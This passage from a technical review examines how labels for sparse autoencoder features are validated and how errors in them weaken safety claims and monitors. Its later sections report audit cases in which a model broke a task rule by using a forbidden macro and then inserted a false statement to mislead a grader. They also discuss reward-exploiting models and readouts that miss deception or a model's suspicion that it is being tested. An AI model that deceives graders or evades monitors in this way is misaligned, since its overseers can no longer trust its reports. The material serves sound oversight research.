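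Three of the same researchers had already measured how well such workers recognize voice qualities. In *Scaling Rich Style-Prompted Text-to-Speech Datasets*, Diwan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) played clips to Mechanical Turk workers and asked whether they heard a quality that earlier annotators had assigned to the speaker, such as "nasal" or "husky". The workers said yes only 48.7% of the time, compared with 68.1% for qualities of a single utterance, such as "whispered". The study didn't test these workers on clips that lacked the quality. If they had wrongly accepted 20% of such clips, even perfect labels would score about 64%.

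In another experiment, the workers did much better, recognizing 88.7% of the speaker qualities, partly because the team had used only those on which at least three of five annotators agreed. The task also differed, since workers saw each quality as part of a fuller description of the clip. When they heard speech from a generator that had not been trained on such qualities, they still reported the requested quality 33.0% of the time. If these reports are treated as false alarms, h − f is 0.557, and the true fit of the Qwen3-TTS labels would be about 76%.

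Trained listeners may not do much better on some qualities. In *Validation of the Acoustic Breathiness Index in Speakers of Finnish Language*, doctors, speech therapists and voice specialists rated how breathy recorded voices were. After the researchers excluded one inconsistent rater, the other eight still agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.435). The voice specialists heard more breathiness than the other two groups. Error rates also depend on which quality is being judged. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026), people compared two clips and chose the one that better matched a description, or a tie. They were right 85.7% of the time about speaking style but only 52.7% about the speaker's age, where guessing gives 33.3%.

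On this evidence, the true fit of the labels for features that passed is probably above 69%. It could be 90%, but only if the raters were wrong almost a third of the time, and nobody has shown that they were.

### Telling the two readings apart

At least two people rated every clip, so the team already has data that could help. If raters err independently at rate e, two of them agree on a clip with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 77% at an error rate of 13% and 56% at an error rate of 32%. With 500 clips, these two agreement rates would be easy to tell apart.

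Agreement near 56% would show that the raters were often wrong and that the labels are more accurate than the ratings suggest. Agreement near 77% would be less conclusive, since raters who make the same mistakes also agree. In that case, the team could test the raters on clips with known answers. For "whispered", these could be recordings of actors who whispered some sentences and spoke others normally. About 100 judgments would distinguish a rater error rate of 13% from one of 32%, provided that these clips are as hard to judge as the real ones.

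Reporting the answers for activating and contrast clips separately would also help. An overall score of 64.4% means that raters said yes 28.8 percentage points more often to activating clips than to contrast clips. That gap could come from yes rates of about 39% and 10%, which would suggest that raters missed the sound or that the labels were too narrow, or from rates of about 90% and 61%, which would suggest that the labels were far too broad.

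### Why most of the successes are voices

The team grouped the 92 successful features by hand, and 72 had labels describing a type of voice. Of these, 37 described male narrators or synthetic-sounding reading voices. The other 20 covered accents, laughter, recording conditions, whispering and a few other things. If the 50 successful features in the human check were typical, about 39 of them had voice labels, so the 64.4% mostly reflects how well crowd workers can judge descriptions of voices.

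The team then tested the remaining eligible features, which brought the total that passed to 684. To find out how varied the voices that activated each feature were, they turned every strongly activating utterance into a vector representing the speaker's voice and grouped similar vectors. The pass rates below are calculated from the team's counts.

| Voices among the activating utterances | Eligible features | Passed | Pass rate |
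| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most five groups | 699 (19.5%) | about 436 (63.7%) | 62% |
| More than five groups | 2,884 (80.5%) | about 248 (36.3%) | 9% |

Evidence about other judges and tasks fits Diwan and colleagues' suggestion that timbre may simply be easier for the judge. Jeon and colleagues found that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly better than people at comparing speakers' ages, at 56.5%, but much worse at comparing speaking styles, at 48.5%. Its accuracy on style was 83.8% when the two clips contained the same words but only 36.6%, barely better than guessing, when the words differed, while people did equally well in both cases. The clips in the Qwen3-TTS study mostly contain different words, so speaking-style features would be harder to judge if the newer Gemini has the same weakness.

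Gemini 3.5 Flash, the judge in the Qwen3-TTS study, also varies in reliability. In *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), its rank correlation with human ratings of synthetic speech ranged from about 0 to about 0.5, depending on which quality of the speech it rated. *ChildVox* (2026) found that it did poorly on children's vocal and body sounds, and that its results changed with the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

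But the design of the tests probably contributes too. If ten clips have similar voices and the eleventh has a random speaker, almost any listener can pick out the eleventh. Nearly any accurate description of the similar voices will separate them from random contrast clips, even if the voice isn't what activates the feature. Suppose a feature responds to the hum of one audiobook studio, where most of the narrators are deep-voiced British men. The label "deep British male narration" could then pass all three tests. Deep-voiced British narrators recorded in other studios would have been better contrast clips.

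Some features may even respond to a single person, although the successful features were active on a median of 26 speaker IDs. About half of the utterances come from a collection that numbers its speakers separately in each batch, so one podcaster can have many IDs. New clips in the label-fit test may therefore come from the same person as the clips the label was based on.

### What "automatically validated" means

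For a feature that passed, Gemini could usually find something the strongest clips share, describe it, and recognize it in new clips. The workers' answers show that these descriptions are better than chance on average, but ten clips per feature are too few to tell which labels are right. If every label were either perfect or useless, about 266 of the 684 labels would be perfect at a rater error rate of 13%, and about 547 at a rate of 32%. Both figures assume that the 50 features in the human check are typical of all 684.

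The tests cover only the extremes of a feature's activity. Whatever the distribution, at most a fifth of the utterances in which a feature is active can be more than two standard deviations above the average. The team therefore took no test clips from at least four-fifths of the utterances in which a feature was active, and a label might be wrong for all of them.

A validated label can also be far too broad. Some features activated strongly on as few as 20 of the 218,400 utterances, so a label could pass easily and still fit thousands of utterances that don't strongly activate the feature.

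A feature that fails the tests may still be meaningful. The failed labels seem to have been nearly useless to the workers, who scored 51.0% with them. But a feature for a brief or subtle sound could fail because Gemini couldn't detect the sound in a long clip, and crowd workers might miss it for the same reason. The 684 features are those that Gemini could describe and check under this procedure. A judge better at recognizing brief sounds or speaking styles might well pass a different set.

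## Checks that need no one to inspect the examples

Researchers can check a label without having a person or AI judge go through the examples, so the result doesn't depend on what Gemini or a crowd worker can hear. They can measure properties of the inputs with software, make new inputs that fit the label, or change the feature's activity and measure the effect on the model's output.

### Measured properties

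Software can measure how high, loud or bright a sound is without putting it into words, which is why Paek and colleagues preferred it to the audio labelers available in October 2025. They trained SAEs on the compressed codes of several audio encoders, using about 31 hours of singing, choral music, drums, guitar and piano. Software measured the pitch, loudness and spectral centroid over time, and the team sorted the measurements into bins, such as the note C5. For each property, they trained a classifier to predict the bin from the list of feature activities f:

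$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W f + b)$$

Feature j adds W_kj f_j to the score for bin k, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a feature has a large weight for C5 and small weights for all other notes, researchers can call it a C5 feature without listening to anything. The team also added the weights for one bin to the feature activities and turned the result back into sound. The chosen property moved toward that bin, and the other two stayed largely the same.

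Good predictions from a whole set of features are weak evidence about any one of them. Koriagin and colleagues trained classifiers on CosyVoice3's activity to tell 500 clips of laughter from 500 clips of neutral speech. At layer 20, a classifier using all the SAE features separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but the single feature with the largest weight reached only 0.695. At layer 16, one feature reached 0.929. The laughter and the neutral speech came from different collections, so the classifier with the perfect score may have learned partly to recognize recording conditions.

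Diwan and colleagues made a broader comparison in Qwen3-TTS and five other speech generators. They used acoustic software and trained classifiers to define 55 concepts, such as high pitch, long pauses and a Scottish accent. When predictions could use every feature, random directions predicted these concepts better than SAE features did. When predictions could use only two features per concept, SAE features did best in Qwen3-TTS but not in the other models. A test of what a feature means should therefore use one or two features at a time.

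Such a search also produces chance matches. Comparing 4,096 features with 55 concepts gives 225,280 pairs, and about 11,000 of them would pass a test with a 5% false alarm rate even if no feature were related to any concept. Diwan and colleagues guarded against this by choosing features on one group of speakers and testing them on another.

In the speech models Whisper and HuBERT, Aparin and colleagues looked for single features that could pick out recordings with a known tag. One HuBERT feature detected whispering with an F1 of 0.6. Whether that is good depends on how common whispering was. If half of the recordings were whispered, always answering "yes" would score 0.67, but if only 2% were, it would score 0.04. Diwan and colleagues correct for this by rescaling F1 so that always answering "yes" scores 0 and a perfect feature scores 1:

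$$nF_1 = \frac{F_1 - F_1^{\text{always yes}}}{1 - F_1^{\text{always yes}}}$$

Aparin and colleagues also matched features to phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. Alignment software marked when each phoneme occurred in 1,000 recordings, and they labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme filled more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. This method could probably have produced a better label for the "ba" feature that a captioning model labeled "a man is speaking".

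The team reports an accuracy of 92% for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT, but they counted a frame as correct if any of its active features had the right phoneme. About 50 features are active per frame. If all 50 had random labels from a list of 40 phonemes, at least one would be right in 72% of frames. The actual figure would be lower, because the team ignored weak activity and many features have no phoneme label. Still, many individual labels could be wrong even when the features together score 92%.

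For features without a matching tag, Aparin and colleagues averaged the spectrograms around the moments when the feature was active. They found the HuBERT features for the beginning and the end of speech this way. Someone still has to look at the average, but this takes seconds. The method works best if the sound looks similar each time and occurs at the same point relative to the feature's activity. Laughs at many different pitches, for example, would average to a blur that could be almost any voice.

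The main limit of all these methods is that they can find only properties that someone thought to measure. Paek and colleagues measured three, and planned to add rhythm, harmony and instruments. With their measurements, the MusicGen feature for wavering bells might be labelled "high and bright", which is true of many other sounds. A feature that responds to the hum of one audiobook studio might be labelled "low pitch" if most of the studio's narrators have deep voices. In both cases the software would return the best match on its list, with no sign that the right answer was missing.

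### Made-to-order inputs

Researchers can also start from the label and make inputs that fit it. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this idea into a general test for image models. An image generator draws pictures from the label, and the researchers run these through the model along with a control set of ordinary photographs. They then compare how strongly the neuron responds to the two groups. One measure is AUROC, with the neuron's own activity as the rating. The other is the difference between the mean activations, divided by the standard deviation on the control photographs:

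$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{generated}} - \bar{a}_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}}$$

On output neurons of four image classifiers, the right labels had an average AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, and random ones 0.44 to 0.49.

This test doesn't require a scorer to recognize anything, so it can expose mistakes that a labeler and a scorer share. If both mistake breath noise for rain, the feature will stay inactive when researchers play real or generated rain to the model under study. This shows that the label "rain" is wrong, but it doesn't identify the right label.

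Labels that look plausible from the strongest examples can fail when tested. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron whose strongest images suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Images generated from the first label activated the neuron 26% of the time, compared with 98% for the second. The paper's method discards labels that fail this test and skips neurons that are not clearly selective. On average, images generated from its labels activated the neuron 86% of the time, compared with 45% to 58% for earlier methods. Part of this lead arises because the method filters labels with the same measure used in the comparison.

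MAIA, an AI agent from 2024, made such tests part of the labeling. It generates or edits images, measures the neuron's response, and uses the result to revise its description and plan the next test. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that writes its experiments as free-form code and can change one detail of an image at a time. But agents are expensive. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, running MAIA on 100 neurons cost about $65 for one image model and $116 for another, including repeat runs for neurons that had no description after the first attempt (about 10 in the first model and about 20 in the second). Even at the lower rate of $0.65 each, a million labels would cost $650,000, thousands of times as much as ordinary text labels.

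Testing a label on generated inputs measures its precision, so a label that is too narrow can pass, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds to all pets. A label that is too broad can also pass if the generator produces almost only typical cases, such as pictures of dogs and cats for "animal".

In April 2026, Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the labeling system *LINE* with three other methods on several image models, using the *CoSy* test on generated images. *LINE* had an average AUROC of 0.95, while the others averaged between 0.76 and 0.84. On real photographs, the team correlated each neuron's activity with SigLIP's rating of how well the label fit the picture. *LINE* again had the highest average correlation, but it was only about 0.05. A low correlation was to be expected, because SigLIP's ratings are noisy and some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Even so, the results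 suggest that images generated from a label can reliably activate a neuron even when the label predicts little of what the neuron does on ordinary photographs.

*LINE* also had an advantage on the generated test. It chooses labels based on pictures generated from them, and the test used the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched *LINE* to a different generator, its score on this test dropped but stayed ahead of the other methods. The two versions scored about the same on real photographs. A fair test should therefore use a generator that wasn't used to choose the labels.

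Editing an existing input is a more specific test than generating a new one, because most of the input stays the same. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image editor to remove only the object named in the label. Removing a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another reduced the activity of the corresponding neurons to almost zero. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or added visible flaws. The activity may then stay high because the object is still there, or drop because of the flaws, so the result doesn't show whether the label is right.

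These methods depend on the generator being able to produce examples that match the label. Kopf and colleagues note that a concept may be missing from a generator's training data, and that generators may handle abstract labels such as "white objects" poorly. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that good enough generators may not exist for specialized fields such as medical and satellite imaging. Consistent with this warning, Meissen and colleagues found that generated contrast images improved GPT-4.1's labels for faces but made them worse for tissue and satellite images.

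A weak generator can make a correct label look wrong. Let g be the share of generated inputs that really show the concept, t the share of those that activate the feature, and u the share of the failed inputs that activate it anyway. Then

$$\text{activation rate} = g\,t + (1-g)\,u$$

Suppose a tissue label is perfect (t = 1) and u = 0.02, but the generator draws the structure correctly only 30% of the time (g = 0.3). The activation rate is then 0.31, only slightly above the 0.26 for the rejected beard label. Researchers can estimate g by having a pathologist check a sample of generated images. This takes far less expert time than reviewing every feature, because the same estimate applies to all labels that mention the structure.

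Sounds and proteins are in some ways easier to edit than tissue images. To test the label "rain", researchers can mix a recording of rain into clips of speech at different volumes. To test a label for a consonant, they can generate "ba" and "pa" in many synthetic voices. In a protein, they can make an exact edit without a generator by replacing one amino acid with another. If the label is "cysteine that binds zinc", they could keep the cysteine and replace the other amino acids that hold the zinc. The feature's activity should drop if the label is right, whereas a feature for cysteine in general should stay active. Such edits would directly test the claims about context that often failed for Boltz-1, although an altered sequence may no longer fold into a working protein.

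### Steering

With steering, researchers leave the examples aside altogether. They change the feature's activity while the model runs and measure the output. In CosyVoice3, Koriagin and colleagues did this through the SAE. They took the feature activities z, shifted the chosen feature, and decoded the result back into the model's activity:

$$z' = z + \alpha\, s \odot \bar{Z}, \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z' + b_d$$

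Here Z̄ holds a typical activation strength for each feature, and α sets the strength of the change. The list s is zero except at the chosen feature, where its sign gives the direction. The team made the change only at speech tokens. They generated speech for 40 voices and 10 texts and measured the results automatically.

| Feature's label | What the team measured | Unsteered | α = −50 | α = +50 or +60 |
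| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laughter-like vocal events | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | – | 0.791 |
| Speaker-gender cues | Probability that the voice is male | 0.629 | 0.944 | 0.063 |
| Speech-rate variation | Duration of voiced sound | 3.96 s | 10.57 s | 2.75 s |

These effects are large, and their direction agrees with the labels. However, they come from three of 16,384 features, and the team had looked for promising candidates by steering features and scoring small samples of the output. The results show that some features can control the speech, but not how many others can or how many of the other labels are right.

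Singh and colleagues tested far more features in MusicGen. They gave the model the prompt "Simple melody" and added a feature's direction at the highest strength the feature had reached on its own examples. They then used CLAP to measure whether the music became more similar to the feature's ten strongest examples. It did for 268 of the 1,071 features (25%) across all six SAEs, and the share ranged from 15.3% to 35.1% depending on the SAE.

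Since any increase counted, a change unrelated to the examples might raise the similarity about half the time. The actual share was lower, at 25%, perhaps because steering at full strength often damaged the music. This figure is hard to interpret without the same test on random directions. Singh and colleagues included random directions in their listening test, but that test covered only the 50 features that had scored best on CLAP.

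Failure to steer a model with a feature is not good evidence against the feature's label. The label describes which inputs activate the feature, while steering shows what later parts of the model do when the feature is active. Similarly, moving a thermometer's needle doesn't warm the room, even if the thermometer is accurate. Steering can also seem to confirm a wrong label. For example, a feature that responds to a sharp intake of breath might be mislabeled "laughter", and steering with it might make the model generate laughter because people often breathe in sharply before laughing.

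Diwan and colleagues measured how often features that predict a concept also change it when steered. For each of their 55 concepts, they took the two SAE features that best predicted it and steered both during 100 generations. They chose the features before seeing any steering results, which avoids selecting only the successes. They measured the typical change in the concept as a fraction of its normal range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

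Across the 55 concepts, the rank correlation between how well the features predicted a concept and how far steering moved it was only 0.20 at layer 19 of Qwen3-TTS and 0.22 at layer 26. In two other speech generators, it was −0.07 (Fish S1) and 0.00 (Fish S2). With so few concepts, 0.20 is compatible with no relationship, and the true value is unlikely to be much above 0.4.

For duration and brightness, how well a feature predicted the property did not match how much steering it changed the property. At layer 19, two features predicted an utterance's duration well, but steering them barely changed it. At layer 26, two features predicted the spectral centroid, a measure of brightness, poorly, yet steering them raised it. Random directions predicted concepts well when all of them were used together, but steering with the best two had almost no effect.

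Principal components did very badly in the label tests on Qwen3-TTS, but the ones that best predicted a concept steered it about as well as SAE features did. A direction can therefore be useful for controlling a model even if no short label describes what activates it. This is another reason to treat label tests and steering results as separate kinds of evidence.

Strong steering can also change much more than the labeled property. In Qwen3-TTS, a constant intervention built up over time and, for example, made the pitch keep rising, so Diwan and colleagues had to reduce it gradually during each utterance. In another speech generator, Higgs TTS 3, steering with SAE features severely degraded the speech. When Aparin and colleagues steered 100 Whisper features to stop the model from mistaking noise for speech, false detections fell by about 70% and the transcription error rate rose only from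 5.1% to 5.5%. At three times the strength, the error rate was 98.4%. If the output breaks down, a classifier may assign a high probability of laughter to a sound no listener would call a laugh. Researchers should therefore measure properties that ought to stay the same, as Diwan and colleagues did, and test several strengths.

Steering is most informative when combined with a test of the inputs. For the laughter feature in CosyVoice3, researchers could play laughs, sharp breaths and coughs to the model and record which ones activate the feature. If only laughs activate it, and steering it produces laughs, the label "laughter" describes both what activates the feature and how it affects the output.

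The table shows which checks are practical for each kind of evidence. Some entries are suggestions that follow from how the methods work.

| Evidence | Measured properties | Made-to-order inputs | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech clips | Pitch, loudness, timing, phonemes | Synthesized speech, mixed recordings | Works for some features of speech generators |
| Sounds without a name | Pitch, loudness and brightness, which may miss the defining quality | Difficult, because a generator needs a description | Compare the output with the feature's own examples |
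| Tissue images | Color, texture, cell counts | Needs a specialized generator that experts have checked | Needs a generator linked to the model, and usually an expert to judge the result |
| Protein sequences | Database annotations, local shape | Exact replacement of amino acids | Shows changes in predicted sequences, whose function still needs testing |

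## Using labels in safety claims

Most labels never go through any of these checks. People tend to use labels as they are, so a wrong one can end up in a safety claim about a model.

### How a wrong label spreads

A hypothetical voice-cloning model has two mislabeled features. One, labeled "deep male narration", is active when the model imitates a well-known politician. The other, labeled "threatening speech", responds to shouting in sports broadcasts. A public database lists both labels, along with a few clips and a score.

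A safety researcher searches the labels for "impersonation" and "threat", finds the sports feature and misses the politician feature. The researcher then builds a monitor, a program that raises an alarm whenever the sports feature is active. It raises alarms during football commentary but not during the imitation. Finally, the auditors write, without showing readers the clips or the score, that the model has a feature for threatening speech and that they found none for impersonation.

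Karne (2026) reports in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* that many researchers and auditors look up features in Neuronpedia, a public directory. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by their automatic descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. If a neuron's description was falsely alarming, its poor performance in Shone and Dunlap's tests would probably have revealed the error. But a useful neuron with a harmless-sounding description might never have been tested.

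Labels also become training data for new tools. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own features, using Neuronpedia labels as the correct answers. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but its Neuronpedia label was about technical terms for computational processes. The trained model correctly described it as a feature for comparisons and contrasts. An AI judge scored this description zero because it didn't match the label.

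In this case, the new tool did not repeat the mistake. But if a labeler makes the same mistake about many features, a model trained on its labels will probably learn it, and a test that uses the same labels as its answer key will score the mistake as correct.

### Claims of presence and claims of absence

If auditors claim that a model has a feature for threatening speech, anyone can play the clips, make new ones or steer the feature, and they will probably notice if the label is wrong. A claim that a model has no feature for impersonation is harder to check because it doesn't identify a feature to examine. People would have to recheck the labels that looked harmless, which are nearly all of them.

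Consider a model with 10,000 labeled features, of which 20 matter for safety. The labels reveal 70% of those 20 and wrongly flag 1% of the rest:

| | Matters for safety | Doesn't matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 14 | about 100 |
| Not flagged | 6 | about 9,880 |

Only about one flag in eight is right, but one listener could check them all in a little over three hours if they heard ten ten-second clips for each feature. Finding the six features that should have been flagged but weren't could take 275 hours. Checking a random sample of 500 unflagged features would take 14 hours, and the sample would have only a 27% chance of including even one of the six, which the listener would still have to recognize.

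A search of the labels may find no relevant features. If each relevant feature's label has a 70% chance of revealing it, independently of the others, the search will miss one such feature 30% of the time, but if the model has three, it will miss all of them only about 3% of the time. Finding nothing would then be fairly good evidence that the model doesn't have several such features. But a labeler that can't recognize sarcasm will mislabel every sarcasm feature, so a search for those features that finds nothing is no evidence that the model lacks them.

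Even perfect labels can't reveal a concept for which the SAE has no feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents audit a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers. Using an SAE trained on general data, the agents found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but no feature for the idea behind the habits, that the scoring program has biases a model can exploit.

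Errors also add up when a claim depends on several labels. Researchers might explain a harmful answer as a chain of ten features, each passing information to the next. If each label is 90% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, all ten are right with a probability of

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If an explanation relies on ten labels that are each 90% reliable, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. For a 90% chance, each label would have to be about 99% reliable. Labels from a single labeler probably aren't independent. If their errors tend to occur together, an average of one label in ten is still wrong, but the chance that all ten are right is higher than 35%, and an explanation that does contain errors will tend to contain more of them.

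### Error rates for text labels

The 90% and 70% are only assumptions. The best evidence about real labels comes from text, where people can check them most easily.

Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions from their trained model that the judge had scored zero. They attributed 43.5% of the zero scores to poor automatic labels, about 27% to the trained model, 18% to features that were active too rarely to describe well, and 11% to mistakes by the judge.

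The 43.5% figure covers only cases where the description and the label disagreed completely, so it isn't the share of all labels that are poor. The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, so at most 24% of descriptions scored zero. If the 100 cases are typical, the poor labels behind those zero scores make up at most about 10% of the tested features. There may be other poor labels that the trained model had learned to imitate, which this analysis would miss.

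Parkhamchuk and Payne checked labels more directly. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 and labeled them with Delphi, a widely used open-source labeling tool. By their criteria, 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 52%. The failures varied in seriousness:

| Problem | Labels |
| --- | --- |
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
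| Describes the input, though the feature is mainly about what the model will write next | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

How much these errors matter depends on what the label is for. If only the two false labels count as wrong, the chance that ten labels are all correct is 66%. If every failure counts, the chance is less than 1%. A label that is too narrow may still help someone understand an example, but it is a poor basis for a monitor.

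The automatic score would not have revealed a problem with Delphi's labels. On 27 features, labels that human experts wrote after careful testing averaged a detection score of 58%, compared with 85% for Delphi's. One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". That label scored 59%, while Delphi's shorter label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the scorer struggles to apply detailed labels. They designed the criteria that favored the experts' labels, so the comparison isn't neutral, but it suggests that picking the highest-scoring label can mean discarding a more complete one.

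### One label for many features

A correct label may also fail to identify a particular feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analyzed hand-written labels for 722 features of two small language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features.

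McCann also measured how much a label narrows down the choice of feature. If n_a features share label a, and there are N features in total, the label leaves an average uncertainty of

$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

For these labels, the result is 2.85 bits. That is the same uncertainty as choosing among about seven equally likely features.

The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" were not interchangeable. The researchers' notes describe some as active in algebra, others in scientific writing and others in several languages. McCann therefore recommends reading a claim that a model uses a "plural nouns" feature to mean that it uses one of them. A monitor that watches one of these features could miss activity in the other 100. An auditor who switches one off and sees no effect can't conclude that the model doesn't use information about plural nouns.

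Many of these features concern grammar, so labels in a random sample might overlap less. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap at least as much but didn't test any. Automatic labels could overlap less if they are longer and more specific.

Ordinary detection scores don't reveal such overlap, because the label "plural nouns" can be accurate for all 101 features. McCann proposes a harder test, in which a scorer uses a feature's label to tell texts that activate only that feature from texts that activate only a similar one. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, this takes about 32 times as much compute as ordinary scoring, which is practical for a handful of features in a safety claim.

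### Labels that hold in one script and fail in another

Karne tested whether labels still apply when the same content appears in another form. Serbian has two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert text from one to the other without changing the words. Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma 3 27B in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. The study used features whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes", and that were active on both the English version of a sentence and a reworded Russian version.

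If such a label is accurate everywhere, the feature should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often it was inactive on them.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
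| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed Serbian Cyrillic almost five times as often as reworded English. Part of this difference arises because only features that responded to English and Russian were included. This selection can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts, which grew from almost nothing at layer 16 to nine percentage points at layer 53. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of a language that were most common in the model's training data.

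The study looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only on earlier tokens would count as a miss. Another feature may also have been active in its place. The miss rates therefore show how far one can rely on a single labeled feature, but they don't show that the model failed to understand the sentence.

Karne gives the example of an auditor who uses a feature labeled "deception" as a monitor. If that feature behaved like the average one at layer 53, it would miss about 7 of every 100 deceptive passages in reworded English and about 35 of every 100 in Serbian Cyrillic. The auditor couldn't tell this from the label. Writing a better label from English examples wouldn't help, because the existing label may already describe the feature's behavior in English accurately.

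### What carries over to sound and images

The arithmetic applies to any kind of data, but the error rates come from studies of text, and nobody has repeated those studies with audio features. Audio labels are probably wrong more often, since sounds are harder for labelers and scorers to identify, but low audio scores alone can't prove this.

There is some direct evidence that labels for speech features overlap. Of the 92 speech features that passed Diwan and colleagues' tests, 37 had labels about male or synthetic-sounding narrators. Someone searching for a particular narrator would probably find dozens of similar labels and have to listen to the clips to tell them apart. Features that the AI judge could hear well were also more likely to pass, so a list of validated features is a poor basis for claiming that something is absent.

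Labels can also fail under new conditions outside text. The viral DNA label for Evo 2 failed in some genomes, although Zafeiriou and colleagues' prostate cancer labels held up at another hospital. For speech, the obvious conditions to test are accents, languages, children's voices and telephone recordings. Researchers can hold the content fixed, as Karne did, by having different people read the same sentences or by playing one recording through different equipment.

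### How laboratories use labels and readouts

AI laboratories now use text descriptions of internal activity in audits before they release a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed a tool that describes a model's whole internal state at one token, whereas a feature label describes one component across many inputs. Such a description is called a readout. One copy of the model turns an activation vector h into a short text, and another copy tries to rebuild the vector from that text. Training improves the share of variation that the rebuilt vector ĥ captures:

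$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average vector. The tools in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. As with SAEs, this objective does not directly reward true descriptions, and the readouts often contain false statements. One readout for a passage about Korean historical records included a specific source that was not in the passage.

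The team found that statements about general themes were more often true than statements about details, and that true statements were more likely to recur at neighboring tokens. But they could test this only for statements about the input text, because nobody can check a statement about the model's internal processing by reading the text.

Anthropic used these readouts in its audits of two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The readouts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Following the lead from the readouts, the team found independent confirmation and the likely cause in the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English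 but their answers had not.

In another case, the team gave Opus 4.6 a rigged calculator that returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Some readouts referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of which features influenced the answer supported the idea that the model had worked out 491 in advance. An auditor who only searched the readouts for "deception" could have wrongly reported a deceptive plan.

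A public summary can also be worded more confidently than the paper it summarizes. Mythos Preview once used a macro (a stored set of commands) although the task forbade it, then added a line to its script stating that it had used none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the readouts "suggest" the model saw this line as a way to mislead a grader. In its public summary, Anthropic writes that the readouts "revealed" the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. The visible behavior makes this interpretation plausible, but the follow-up experiment in the paper used a different model, Opus 4.6.

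### What a readout can miss

The same study tested whether readouts can show that a model suspects it is being tested. For each transcript, the team took readouts at 50 random tokens of the model's response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of them mentioned a test. Even if only 1% of readouts mentioned a test by mistake, independently of each other, this rule would flag 39% of ordinary transcripts. In fact, it flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

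This is good evidence that the readouts carry real information about such suspicions, but they also missed some. In one test, the model wrote that it might be in an evaluation more often than this suspicion appeared in the readouts. The suspicion was missing even from readouts at tokens right next to these passages. If readouts can miss something the model has just written, they can surely miss a thought it never wrote. An audit in which no readout mentions deception is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't deceptive.

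Researchers can measure what a readout misses if they know what it should contain. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe an improved version of another Anthropic tool, which lists words for the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The new version filters out spurious words, and in their tests it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably.

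Such measurements are becoming more important. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety work soon, including monitoring and investigations of misbehavior. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so auditors learn less from reading it. According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. As written reasoning becomes less informative, auditors will also have less to check these monitors' readouts against.

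### Labels as leads

Researchers who use labels and readouts in audits can reply that they treat these only as leads and use other tests to decide what goes into the report. The Russian case supports them, as does the audit of the deliberately flawed model, where agents with readouts identified the root cause without access to the training data, even though readouts contain false details. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) makes a related argument in explaining why Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to work directly on practical problems and measure progress by experiment. Some wrong labels are acceptable if a tool helps auditors find real problems.

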